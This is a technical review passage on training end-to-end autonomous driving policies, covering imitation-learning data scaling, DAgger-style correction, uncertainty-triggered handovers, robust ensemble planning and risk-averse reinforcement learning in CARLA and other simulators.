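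Closed-loop results stopped improving much sooner. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre. Larger networks did not help. These routes mainly tested lane keeping, which had by far the most data, so a shortage of ordinary lane-keeping data probably didn't cause the plateau. Naumann and colleagues attribute it partly to states that the recorded drivers never reached. Differences between simulated and real camera images may also have contributed, although training on altered images did not remove the plateau.

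*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with about 4 million examples, or 30,000 hours. Open-loop error fell in proportion to X^−0.188, where X is the number of examples, so each doubling of the data cut it by about 12%. In closed loop, the safety score rose quickly at first, but growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that the closed-loop results of cloned policies leveled off, after about 20,000 scenes. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a longer round of imitation training produced both the lowest open-loop error in its group of variants and the largest increase in at-fault failures.

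Well-chosen examples reduce error more than the same number of general ones. Zheng and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant and raised the number of examples of one rare manoeuvre, joining a main road from a side road, from 643 to 2,569. The open-loop error on that manoeuvre fell by about a quarter. According to their power law, quadrupling the whole dataset would cut the average error by a similar amount, but starting from 2 million examples, that would take 6 million new ones instead of 1,926. Targeting examples this way requires developers to know which situation is missing and be able to record it.

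### False cues

A policy trained on narrow data can also reach a low loss by relying on the wrong inputs. Suppose a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light. At 20 frames a second, that makes 600 frames, and in all but one of them the driver's next action is to keep the brake on. A policy that receives the car's past motion as an input can match the driver in 599 frames by continuing that motion, without using the image of the light. When it drives by itself, it may stop at a red light and never start moving again.

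*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the general problem of a policy relying on something that accompanies the expert's decision in the recordings but does not cause it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for cases where the false cue is the previous action. Adding more ordinary driving data does little to correct this, because the driver also repeats the previous action in most of the new frames. Zheng and colleagues suspect that causal confusion is one reason their policies did not reliably obey traffic rules, even with millions of examples.

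An ensemble may miss the problem, because networks that have all learnt to continue the car's past motion will agree at the red light.

Engineers can withhold the cue during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a method that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples. KE:SAI first trains its network to perceive the scene, then adds the car's speed as an input, and finally adds the three points that mark the route ahead. It hides each point 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples in that final stage contain none. These fixes target different cues, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), which reviews such failures across robotics, concludes that nobody has shown that a fix for one failure works on another.

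### A CARLA study that widened the demonstrations

Kieto's September 2026 CARLA study expanded the demonstrations in three stages. The first used about seven minutes of manual driving in one small town. The resulting policy followed the road but collided in roughly one run in ten. The second extended the recordings to some hours of driving.

In the third stage, a program collected the demonstrations. It went through every starting point on the map, worked out whether a car could go left, right or straight on at the next junction, and let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. The autopilot picks its turns at random, so the program checked which way the car had gone and kept the recording only if there were not yet enough examples of that manoeuvre. The final policy trained on 448 of these recordings, or 3.3 hours.

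Although the recordings were balanced, 89% of the training windows still show straight driving, because most of each recording comes before or after the junction. The policy's error on right turns was nearly twice its error on straight roads.

In closed loop, the policy drove for hours without a collision on both training and new routes. It followed a curved multi-lane road in a new town, although the two training towns have only two-lane streets. It also sometimes steered back after leaving the lane or the road, even though the data contained no recordings made to teach recovery. The closest thing was a random offset at the start of each recording, of at most 25 centimetres to the side and 3 degrees.

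The recordings and tests had no traffic, so the policy could not learn to give way or keep its distance, or be tested on either. The autopilot also ignored traffic lights and signs, and the weather never changed.

Kieto describes the closed-loop results as observations, made without a fixed set of routes or a count of failures, and did not compare the three stages under equal conditions. The policy also received the centre line of the lane from the simulator's map, which may explain much of its success in the new town and its returns to the road. Kieto proposes a further test that would measure recovery but not avoidance, by starting the car up to 3 metres off the centre line and up to 30 degrees askew and counting how often it gets back within five seconds.

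### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

DAgger collects extra data in the states that the learner reaches. Engineers first train a policy on the demonstrations and let it drive, often sharing control with the expert. The expert gives the right action for each state along the way. The engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. If the policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the next dataset contains the view from there and the expert's correction.

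*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to teach a lane-keeping model to turn at junctions. The original model passed 19% of 57 simulated turns. Training on recorded driving raised this to 51%, and a DAgger stage raised it to 76%. Leaving out the labels for states the policy had reached itself lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points on each of three benchmarks.

Even a very small error can make a model fail. Gao and colleagues took turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. Each model failed between a fifth and a third of these turns when the car was rotated in the direction that model handled worse.

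Plain DAgger can also fill the dataset with routine driving, because it keeps every state from every drive and most of them show a car following its lane. Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) found this problem in CARLA in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*. In dense traffic under the training conditions, 46% of drives succeeded after each of the first two rounds, but only 36% after the third.

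Prakash and colleagues instead kept only the states in which the policy's braking differed most from the expert's, and held the dataset at ten hours by removing older expert data at random. Combined with disturbed expert driving and an ensemble of the policies from all rounds, these changes produced about 87% of the expert's performance. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from an early version of CARLA with a weak expert, which completed 71% of the dense-traffic drives in the training conditions and 43% in a new town with new weather.

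### Adding noise and moving the car

Engineers can create mistakes for the expert to correct instead of waiting for the learner to make them. In noise injection, software disturbs the steering while the expert drives. The car drifts, the expert steers back, and the recording pairs each view with the expert's intended command. A method called DART adjusts the noise to resemble the learner's errors. In Prakash and colleagues' tests, DART did about as well as simple hand-designed disturbances and worse than their version of DAgger. Steering noise makes a car drift sideways but rarely brings it close to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

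Engineers can also use recorded drives to create examples of the car off its path. *SimScale* (2025) shifts the car away from its recorded path, generates the camera images from the new position and uses a program to produce the path the car should follow from there. One version of the program leads the car back towards the human driver's path, while another plans a new path using full information about the scene.

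Gao and colleagues tested whether this kind of practice improves ordinary driving. They pushed the car off its line at junctions, labelled the way back and trained their DAgger policy further on these examples. The policy then completed 23 of 27 turns in which they pushed the car, compared with 14 for a copy that had trained equally long without the new data. On turns without a push, it did worse than the copy on one of the three benchmarks and no better on the other two.

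The new policy had also come to rely on the route line from the navigation input for its corrections, but on one benchmark this line runs metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 turns there that the earlier policy had driven cleanly, the new one managed 2 with the original line and 11 with an accurate one. So a policy can learn to recover from staged errors without getting better at handling its own errors.

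### Asking for help when the policy is uncertain

In HG-DAgger, a human expert watches the policy drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's driving during these interventions goes into the dataset. The policy is an ensemble, and HG-DAgger records how much its members disagree at each takeover. It averages the last quarter of these readings to set the threshold above which a state counts as uncertain.

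Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. In simulation, the policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, it neither collided nor left the road, while a cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The simulation result shows that disagreement can detect dangerous states, but the trained policy does not use the threshold when it drives. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work a more cautious controller that would take over when disagreement exceeds the threshold.

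*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) presents UAIL, a method in which an uncertainty estimate triggers a takeover by a human driver. The software passes each input through the network 20 times with dropout on. It scores each frame by the spread of the outputs and their change since the previous frame, then adds up the scores over a short window. When the total exceeds a threshold, the driver takes control. The driver's actions become training labels, and the engineers retrain the policy.

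Cui and colleagues had 12 people collect two hours of driving with each of three methods, then tested the resulting policies at junctions:

| Collection method | Infraction rate during collection | Success in the training town | Success in a new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching between policy and driver | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
| Random steering noise | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| UAIL | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

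UAIL made data collection safer and produced the best policy in the new town, but in the training town it scored only one point higher than random noise.

Prakash and colleagues had less success with uncertainty. When they used dropout variance to choose which states to keep, success rose from 36% to 39% in the training conditions but fell from 40% to 36% in new weather. Choosing by braking error raised success to 50% in the training conditions and 57% in new weather. Most failures in their dense traffic came from inadequate braking, and a network can brake too late without its outputs varying much. Choosing states by uncertainty can therefore reveal gaps in the data without always revealing the ones that cause crashes. These results do not directly contradict those of Cui and colleagues, who tested junctions and used a score that also reflects changes over time.

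### Recovery compared with avoidance

These procedures change which states the dataset contains, but the policy still learns to do what the expert would do in each one. With DAgger, for example, the policy at the tram track junction takes route A nine times in ten, and the expert labels each frame on the track. After several rounds, the summed uncertainty on A might fall from 4 to 0.5, which leaves little reason to avoid the route.

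But suppose the budget runs out after one round, when the uncertainty is still 3. Most of the expert's labels at the junction are still A, so the policy takes A nine times in ten.

UAIL comes closer to avoidance because a driver takes over when uncertainty rises and can keep the car out of a series of bad states. But the driver does this only during data collection, and the policy learns the driver's actions, not the rule for when to take over. The driver may also take over too late to change route, as would happen at the tram track. Cui and colleagues suggest that future work could use the uncertainty estimate to improve the policy through reinforcement learning.

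RoG-DAgger teaches a policy to act early. Zhong and colleagues let SimLingo drive in CARLA until it commits an infraction, then go back to the states that led up to it. Where the expert predicts a collision, a program simulates several combinations of path and speed, and if it finds one that prevents the collision, that combination becomes the label. Like the cautious expert in *LEAD*, the program considers only road users within the policy's field of view. In separate drives, the expert takes over once braking alone would no longer prevent a collision but a change of path still could.

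With this training, the success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, and the driving score on the longer routes of Longest6 v2 rose from 22 to 45. Leaving out the labels from before the takeovers lowered the Bench2Drive success rate by 5.6 points.

Imitation can teach a car to prevent problems when the expert's labels include preventive actions. RoG-DAgger's labels are designed to prevent collisions and other infractions. If the expert predicts no such problem on the tram track, it labels continuing as the correct action, however uncertain the policy is there.

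None of these experiments measured how often a trained policy entered uncertain regions, so their gains are not evidence of active avoidance.

### Would enough coverage make avoidance unnecessary?

Some results suggest that enough training data could leave few situations to avoid, because a policy does not need a recording of every situation. Zheng and colleagues left two kinds of scene out of training: steering around an obstacle at motorway speed, and queuing to turn. With 50,000 training examples, the model's open-loop error was larger on these scenes than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the error on the obstacle scenes was lower than on the comparison scenes. The training data contained fast driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles separately, and the model had learnt to combine them.

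Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect in closed-loop tests. On Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with unfamiliar objects and layouts, RoG-DAgger raised the success rate from 55% to 63%. The policy stopped at fully blocked roads, although the extra training routes did not include that exact scenario.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 rare kinds of situation, each occurring on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that a single recording is enough to learn one. After 30,000 hours of recording, about 5% of the kinds, or 50, would still be missing from the data. One car would meet one of these about once in 200 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet them about 50 times on its first day.

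Under these assumptions, the fleet could fill most of the gaps within days, which is a strong argument for collecting more data. This would be harder in real driving because some situations are far rarer than others, new road layouts and vehicles keep appearing, and one recording is seldom enough. The fleet's recordings also contain the policy's own actions, so an expert would still have to label them, and each car would have to drive through an unfamiliar situation to record it.

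Current policies also have trouble with much more ordinary driving. After the DAgger stage of training, Gao and colleagues' policy still failed about a quarter of the turns on one benchmark and about half on the other two, while recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

Some situations missing from the demonstrations, such as driving through flood water, are too dangerous to record on the road. Sensible drivers avoid the flood, so the recordings show only their detours. A policy can copy these detours when it can detect the flood, but drivers don't detour around a road that is unfamiliar only to the policy.

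## Using uncertainty at driving time with an imitation-trained model

A car can compute its policy's uncertainty while driving, even though the recorded driving used for training does not contain it. Engineers can therefore leave an imitation-trained model unchanged and add a rule or a planner that responds to the uncertainty. The simplest rules slow or stop the car or hand control to a person. A planner can compare possible paths and choose one that all the networks in an ensemble score as acceptable.

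### Slowing down, stopping and handing over

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested a rule of this kind in CARLA. Their steering network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so the software can draw many slightly different networks from it and give each one the same camera image. The confidence in a steering angle is the share of these networks whose output lies close to it. If 65 out of 100 do, the confidence is 0.65. The rule combines confidence with mutual information:

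| Confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | Drive normally |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and ask the operator to take over |

The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a straight road. In unfamiliar conditions, the rule raised the estimated probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90 (each ±0.05). Under the same rule, in the scene the network had trained on, the car stayed safe and never stopped to ask for help.

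The margin comes from a standard formula for the number of simulated runs, n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²), where θ is the margin and γ is the chance of exceeding it. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 runs. The margin covers chance variation between runs of the same scene, but not other roads or obstacles. The conditions were new to the network, but Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose in earlier runs towards the obstacle.

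Wintel and colleagues' rule, which stops the car when its candidate paths differ too much in speed, had a smaller effect in ordinary simulated traffic. On the LAV benchmark in CARLA, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre, but more runs timed out. On the busier Longest6 routes, these collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car completed less of each route and its driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9. Wintel and colleagues also tried making the car drive slightly slower everywhere. This raised the LAV score by a similar amount but caused more timeouts, which suggests that the rule brakes at better moments.

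The model's most uncertain moments may have little to do with missing training data. Of the 100 most uncertain situations in one Longest6 evaluation, 83 involved other road users. Speed variance can't distinguish unfamiliar traffic from traffic that is hard to predict, so a car that brakes when the variance is high may be reacting to either.

The car also has to start braking early enough. At 50 km/h, it needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and about 24 at half that deceleration. *Mosaic* (2026), which combines a learned planner with a rule-based one, applies emergency braking at the higher rate only when neither planner's path passes a safety check. Unlike an uncertainty threshold, this trigger doesn't stop the car for harmless novelty such as oddly coloured lane markings, but it depends on the check detecting what is wrong with the path.

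On a motorway, stopping can be more dangerous than carrying on. *GEMINUS* (2025) keeps the car moving by switching to a general-purpose driving network when it is unclear which of several specialised networks suits the scene. In tests on Bench2Drive, it used the general network about 6% of the time. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes consulting a slower, more capable model in the cloud only when the likely improvement to the plan justifies the delay.

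### Choosing a path that every network accepts

Robust imitative planning uses an ensemble to choose the car's path. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained K networks on pairs consisting of an observation x and the path y that the expert drove next. Each network learns how likely the expert would be to drive any given path from that observation. It works through the path one position at a time, and the path's score is the sum of the log probability densities:

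log qₖ(y | x) = Σₜ log pₖ(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x)

Here sₜ is the car's position at step t and k is the network's index. A path gets a high score if every part of it resembles what the expert would do.

While the car drives, a navigation system supplies a goal location G a short way ahead. The planner then looks for the path with the best worst score:

y* = arg max over y of [minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)]

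The second term is higher for paths that end closer to the goal. The planner starts from a rough path and adjusts it in small steps that increase the total. A separate controller turns the resulting path into steering, throttle and braking, and the planner repeats the process as new observations arrive. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from 64 fixed paths taken from the expert's driving. This method was about 20 times faster and performed equally well in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones.

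Suppose the car has reached the roadworks and the planner is comparing two paths. These scores are invented, and both paths end equally close to the goal:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: follow the old lane markings | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.67 | −9 |
| 2: slow down and follow the cones | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.33 | −5 |

Plan 1 has the higher average score, but its worst score is lower than plan 2's. Because the scores are logarithms, network 3 rates plan 1 as about 3,000 times less likely than the other two networks do. Perhaps networks 1 and 2 learnt to follow painted lines, while network 3 learnt to keep away from objects. The scores don't show which networks are right, but if plan 1 could end in a crash, one very low score is a good reason to reject it.

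The worst-case rule chooses the path with the highest worst score, even if the networks agree more about another path. For example, plan 2, whose worst score is −5, would beat a path with scores of −6, −6 and −6, even though the networks agree completely about that path. The rule also gives no protection when all the networks give a bad path a high score.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL to test planners on roads unlike those in their training data. Every planner learned from CARLA's autopilot in a single town. The benchmark then tested each one on turns at unusual angles, hills, roundabouts and the streets of a busy town, with ten runs for each pair of start and destination. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

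The table gives the success rate, with infractions per kilometre in brackets. The single-network planner uses the same kind of path score without an ensemble.

| Task | Single network | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 74% (5.56) | 84% (7.86) | 87% (4.91) |
| Hills | 70% (6.87) | 98% (0.26) | 88% (1.83) |
| Roundabouts | 20% (6.19) | 38% (5.48) | 42% (4.32) |
| Busy town | 47% (8.47) | 65% (5.86) | 63% (3.17) |

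Worst-case planning succeeded more often than the single network on all four tasks. The evidence is stronger for roundabouts than for abnormal turns. The gap was 22 points on roundabouts, with standard errors of 6 and 9, and 13 points on abnormal turns, with standard errors of 14 and 11. On hills, the less cautious method of averaging the scores did better than worst-case planning.

Infractions did not always fall. On abnormal turns, averaging raised both the success rate and the infraction rate, and the worst-case planner's small reduction in infractions was well within the margin of error. On roundabouts, a camera-based planner from earlier work committed fewer infractions per kilometre than either version of robust imitative planning, but it succeeded in only 8% of its runs.

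Filos and colleagues tested whether an ensemble would do better than one network even without accounting for disagreement among the networks. They included a planner that chose the path with the highest score from any single network. It succeeded in 6% of roundabout runs, compared with 42% for the worst-case planner, so the improvement came from how the planner combined the scores.

Filos and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement could serve as a warning. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance of the ensemble's scores helped to predict the crashes, but the single network's own score did not.

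### Asking an expert during the drive

More than half of the roundabout runs still failed, so Filos and colleagues added a way to ask for help. Their adaptive version, AdaRIP, first chooses a path y* as before and then measures how much the networks disagree about it:

u(y*) = Varₖ[log qₖ(y* | x)]

If this variance exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the path instead. The car follows that path, and the software adds it to the training data and updates the networks before the drive continues. In the invented example, the variance is about 14.2 for plan 1 and 0.2 for plan 2. With a threshold of 1, the expert would supply the path if the planner chose plan 1, but not if it chose plan 2.

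Filos and colleagues tested AdaRIP on the tasks that had gone worst, and its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which can take over instantly, whereas a person needs time to look up and understand the scene. AdaRIP can also lose older skills as it learns new ones, a problem that Filos and colleagues left open. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that, in tests of six driving models on recorded drives, a newer adaptation method removed an average of only 30% of the increase in collision rate caused by heavy image noise.

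Even an instant takeover can come too late to prevent a crash. Zhong and colleagues examined states shortly before collisions in CARLA and calculated whether the car would still crash if it followed the expert's plan from each one. It would have crashed in a notable share of them.

An uncertainty threshold can also miss situations where the policy needs help or trigger unnecessary requests. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each from a driving simulator. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, a human expert saw a need to intervene, but the policy's uncertainty stayed below the threshold. Later in training, uncertainty triggered a request for help on a bend that the policy could already handle.

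Cai and colleagues replaced the threshold on uncertainty with a network that estimates whether a person would intervene. They trained it to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for actions by the policy that differ substantially from them. Training also pulls each moment's estimate towards a slightly reduced version of the next moment's estimate. A likely intervention therefore raises the estimates for the moments before it, so the car can ask for help before making the mistake. Compared with an earlier method based on uncertainty, the new method improved human takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40%.

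The threshold can also adjust automatically. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on robot arms, lowers it when the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, a sign that the request for help came too late. It raises the threshold when the robot would have done much the same as the expert. Both methods improve the timing of requests for help, but they don't teach the policy to choose routes where it would need less help.

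### A newer planner that requires two scorers to agree

*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar caution to current driving models. Its planner starts with a path from an existing model, searches for better ones nearby and compares them using two scorers, networks that predict how well a path will perform. The scorers come from two different driving models and receive no further training. For most of the search, a new path can replace the current one only if both scorers predict an improvement. This rule excludes a path with predicted gains of 5 and −1 but allows one with gains of 2 and 1. If several paths qualify, the planner ranks them by the smaller of their two predicted gains.

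Rao and colleagues showed the need for a second scorer when they added 960 candidate paths to the 64 that each of six planners had proposed. The best available path improved for every planner, but the path chosen by a single scorer became 1.5 to 1.9 points worse on a 100-point scale. More candidates also gave the scorer more chances to overrate one. Selecting with both scorers gave results 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than selecting with one. Robust imitative planning faces the same risk because it adjusts each path to raise its score. Taking the worst of several scores makes one network's error less likely to determine which path is chosen.

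On 12,146 recorded scenes, the original model produced 198 plans that scored zero. DriveTTO raised about 102 of these above zero but created 41 new zeros, so the share of failed plans fell from 1.63% to 1.13%. It also lowered the plan's score by more than 20 points in 118 scenes. Adding a stricter check early in the search reduced these large losses to 52, but also reduced the share of failed plans rescued from 51% to 26%.

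DriveTTO took a median of 1.31 seconds to produce a plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 18 metres. It did better than one of its underlying models in a closed-loop simulator, but the simulator waited for each plan. The two scorers predict driving quality, so they don't penalise a path through an unfamiliar area if both predict that it will go well. These results support checking a plan with more than one network, but they don't show that the car avoided places where its networks were uncertain.

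### Why a short plan cannot choose the side road

Robust imitative planning can avoid uncertainty over short distances. If its networks disagree about a path close to the cones but agree about a wider one, the car can take the wider path before it reaches the cones. But its plans cover only about four seconds, or 56 metres at 50 km/h. The side road is 200 metres before the roadworks, so when the car has to turn, the roadworks are still more than 14 seconds away and too far ahead for its plans to include.

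At the side road, all the networks give driving straight on a high score, because the road within the next 56 metres is familiar. The navigation system has also placed the goal straight ahead, so turning off would lower the total score. Once the roadworks come within range, every path the car can still take may get a low score from at least one network, and the planner can only pick the best of them.

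Planning further ahead would not fully solve this. At the tram track junction, nine of the ten recorded drivers took route A, so every network could still give a long path along A a high score. That score is an estimate, made at the junction, of how likely the expert would be to drive the path, and it doesn't measure how much the networks will disagree once the tram track fills the camera image.

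The planner also doesn't learn from a bad crossing. Its networks stay the same, so it will make the same choice at the junction the next day. AdaRIP does change the networks, but like DAgger, it only makes the car better at driving route A.

CARNOVEL could not have shown this kind of avoidance, because its tasks send the car through unfamiliar places. A car that succeeds at a roundabout has coped with it, which Filos and colleagues reasonably call recovery. A test of avoidance would also have to offer the car a familiar alternative route.

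## How reinforcement learning carries the cost of uncertainty back to earlier decisions

To choose well at the tram track junction, a car needs an estimate of what usually happens later on each route. A planner that looks four seconds ahead cannot supply this estimate, but reinforcement learning can learn it by having the policy drive both routes many times in a simulator. If uncertainty counts as a cost, the estimate for route A will include the cost of the uncertainty at the tram track, even though the track is still out of sight.

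### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return is the sum of all the rewards that the policy receives from one step onwards, with later ones usually counting for less. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, define it as:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value function q(s, a) is the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. The return from one step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

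q(s, a) = E[r + γ q(s′, π(s′))]

The next state is s′, and E is the average over everything that chance decides. Because of this relation, training can correct the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, without waiting for the drive to end. Q-learning does so after every step:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The learning rate η sets the size of each correction. Taking the maximum means assuming that the car will choose the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that outputs these estimates.

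Engineers can add an uncertainty cost to the reward, with a weight λ:

r_λ = r − λ u(s′)

A penalty on uncertainty at the next state s′ did not help in the cloning loss, but it can help in a simulator, where the policy's own action produces s′ and the ensemble can measure the uncertainty there.

### The junction with an uncertainty cost

Suppose the car loses one point per second and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Route A takes 30 seconds and has a summed uncertainty of 4, so its return is −(30 + 4λ). Route B takes 40 seconds and has a summed uncertainty of 0.5, so its return is −(40 + 0.5λ). The simulator ends each drive after 60 seconds, so a car that waits at the junction, where everything is familiar, gets a return of −60.

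| Weight λ | Route A | Route B | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −40 | −60 | A |
| 2 | −38 | −41 | −60 | A |
| 4 | −46 | −42 | −60 | B |
| 50 | −230 | −65 | −60 | Waiting |

In this example, λ is the number of seconds the car will give up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. B becomes better than A when 3.5λ exceeds 10, at a λ of about 2.9. When λ is above 40, waiting is better than either route, and the car never moves. If an ensemble's outputs were ten times as large, λ would have to be between 0.29 and 4 for the car to choose B, so engineers must reset λ for each new ensemble.

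A calculation shows how the penalty for uncertainty reaches the junction during training. Suppose λ is 4 and route A has three ten-second stages: an ordinary approach, the tram track and an ordinary road beyond it. If all the uncertainty arises on the track, the rewards are −10, −26 and −10. Every estimate starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the car drives route A three times.

| After drive | Estimate for A at the junction | Estimate at the start of the track | Estimate after the track |
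|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 2 | −36 | −36 | −10 |
| 3 | −46 | −36 | −10 |

After the second drive, A's estimated cost is still lower than B's cost of 42. After the third, the estimate for A at the junction includes the full cost, and the policy switches to B. The view from the junction is as familiar as before, and the ensemble's uncertainty there has not changed. Real training uses shorter steps and smaller corrections, so it needs many more drives.

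Reinforcement learning produced this switch by training the policy on the results of its own choice, which behaviour cloning could not have done. The crossing received a low reward, and the updates carried that reward back through ten seconds of ordinary driving to the decision that had led to the crossing.

Discounting limits how far back a cost can usefully influence decisions. At the roadworks, the turning onto the side road is about 14 seconds before the first cones. If the policy makes one decision a second and γ is 0.95, about 49% of the cost remains at the turning. If it makes 20 decisions a second and γ is 0.99, only about 6% remains, even though the higher γ discounts less per decision.

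The car also needs to be able to tell one junction from another. Suppose that one in ten similar-looking junctions leads to an odd layout with an uncertainty of 4, and the rest lead to ordinary roads with an uncertainty of 0.5. The expected uncertainty on route A is then 0.85. With a λ of 4, the total cost is 33.4 points for A and still 42 for B, so the policy takes A everywhere, including at the junction with the tram track. To avoid the track, the policy would need a road sign, a map or a record of earlier trips among its inputs.

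### Avoiding only what the reward makes costly

Without the uncertainty cost, reinforcement learning takes route A every time, because A takes 30 seconds and B takes 40. A cloned policy that chooses each route as often as the drivers did takes B one time in ten. Plain reinforcement learning would learn to avoid A if the policy crashed there often enough. If a crash carried a penalty of 1,000 points and happened on 2% of crossings, A's average penalty would be 50 points, 30 for time and 20 for crashes, compared with 40 for B. But the policy would avoid A only because it had crashed there, and it would still accept any unfamiliar place where nothing had yet gone wrong.

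The penalty for a collision may be too small to make a policy avoid a known danger. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained policies to drive a 12-metre truck across a simulated junction where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. The policy received 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision or for coming too close to another vehicle, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. When traffic was sparse, a policy that maximised the average return drove through at full speed unless it could see a car coming. It took 15.8 seconds on average and collided in 10.8% of test runs.

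The policy had learnt the behaviour its reward favoured. A rough calculation from the averages gives this way of driving a discounted return of about 3.5. A more careful crossing that takes 24 seconds and almost never ends in a collision earns only about 2.9, because the 10 points arrive later. Raising the penalty for a collision to 100 would give the careful crossing the higher return.

### Value estimates that give more weight to bad outcomes

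Engineers can also make a policy more cautious by changing which outcomes it averages. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z is in its worst share α]

Z is the return, which varies from drive to drive. With α equal to 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. With α equal to 0.5, it is the average of only the worse half of the outcomes, so a crash that happens in 11% of drives makes up 22% of the outcomes averaged. Calculating CVaR requires the value function to estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of a single average.

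Hoel and colleagues trained such a policy with α set to 0.5. The truck slowed down before the hidden part of the junction, so that it could stop if a car appeared. Collisions fell from 10.8% to 0.1%, and the average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24 seconds. In a second test with denser traffic, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduced collisions from 1.7% to 0.2% and lengthened the crossing from 33 to 45 seconds. The other cars did not try to avoid the truck, so the collision rates are useful only for comparing policies.

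This policy acted before any car came into view, which shows that a value function can carry the penalty for a possible collision back to an earlier choice of speed. The result does not show that the policy would avoid unfamiliar places, because it had practised at the same kind of junction for three million training steps and was responding to uncertainty about whether a car was coming.

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) extended CVaR to epistemic uncertainty by training several value networks that each output a distribution of returns, then pooling the distributions before taking the worst outcomes. In an invented example, three networks all predict a return of exactly 10 if the car brakes. If it holds its speed, two of them predict 15, and the third gives equal chances to 15 and −9. The pooled average for holding speed is 11, so a policy that maximises the average would hold speed.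 But the worst third of the pooled outcomes averages only 3, compared with 10 for braking, so a policy that maximises CVaR would brake.

Averaging the three networks' separate CVaR values would give 7 for holding speed. The drop from 7 to 3 is the penalty for disagreement, and Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling never gives a higher figure than separate averaging. In one simulated rollover, only one network had detected the danger, and the average return stayed high while CVaR fell sharply.

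Each network also learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, so if the networks' estimates differ on a tram track, the Bellman updates can carry that difference back to the junction. Several copies of a cloned policy would still output the same action at the junction.

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on high-speed off-road driving. The policy starts with a low speed limit, and training raises the limit only as the value networks' uncertainty about faster driving falls. On flat simulated ground, a standard method, soft actor-critic (SAC), rolled the car over 287 times in 250,000 training steps. RACER rolled it over 69 times, or 122 times without the parts that handle epistemic uncertainty. RACER also reached a higher final speed than SAC, 6.81 metres per second compared with 5.87. A real tenth-scale car failed twice with RACER and four times with SAC, which is too few failures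 to compare the methods.

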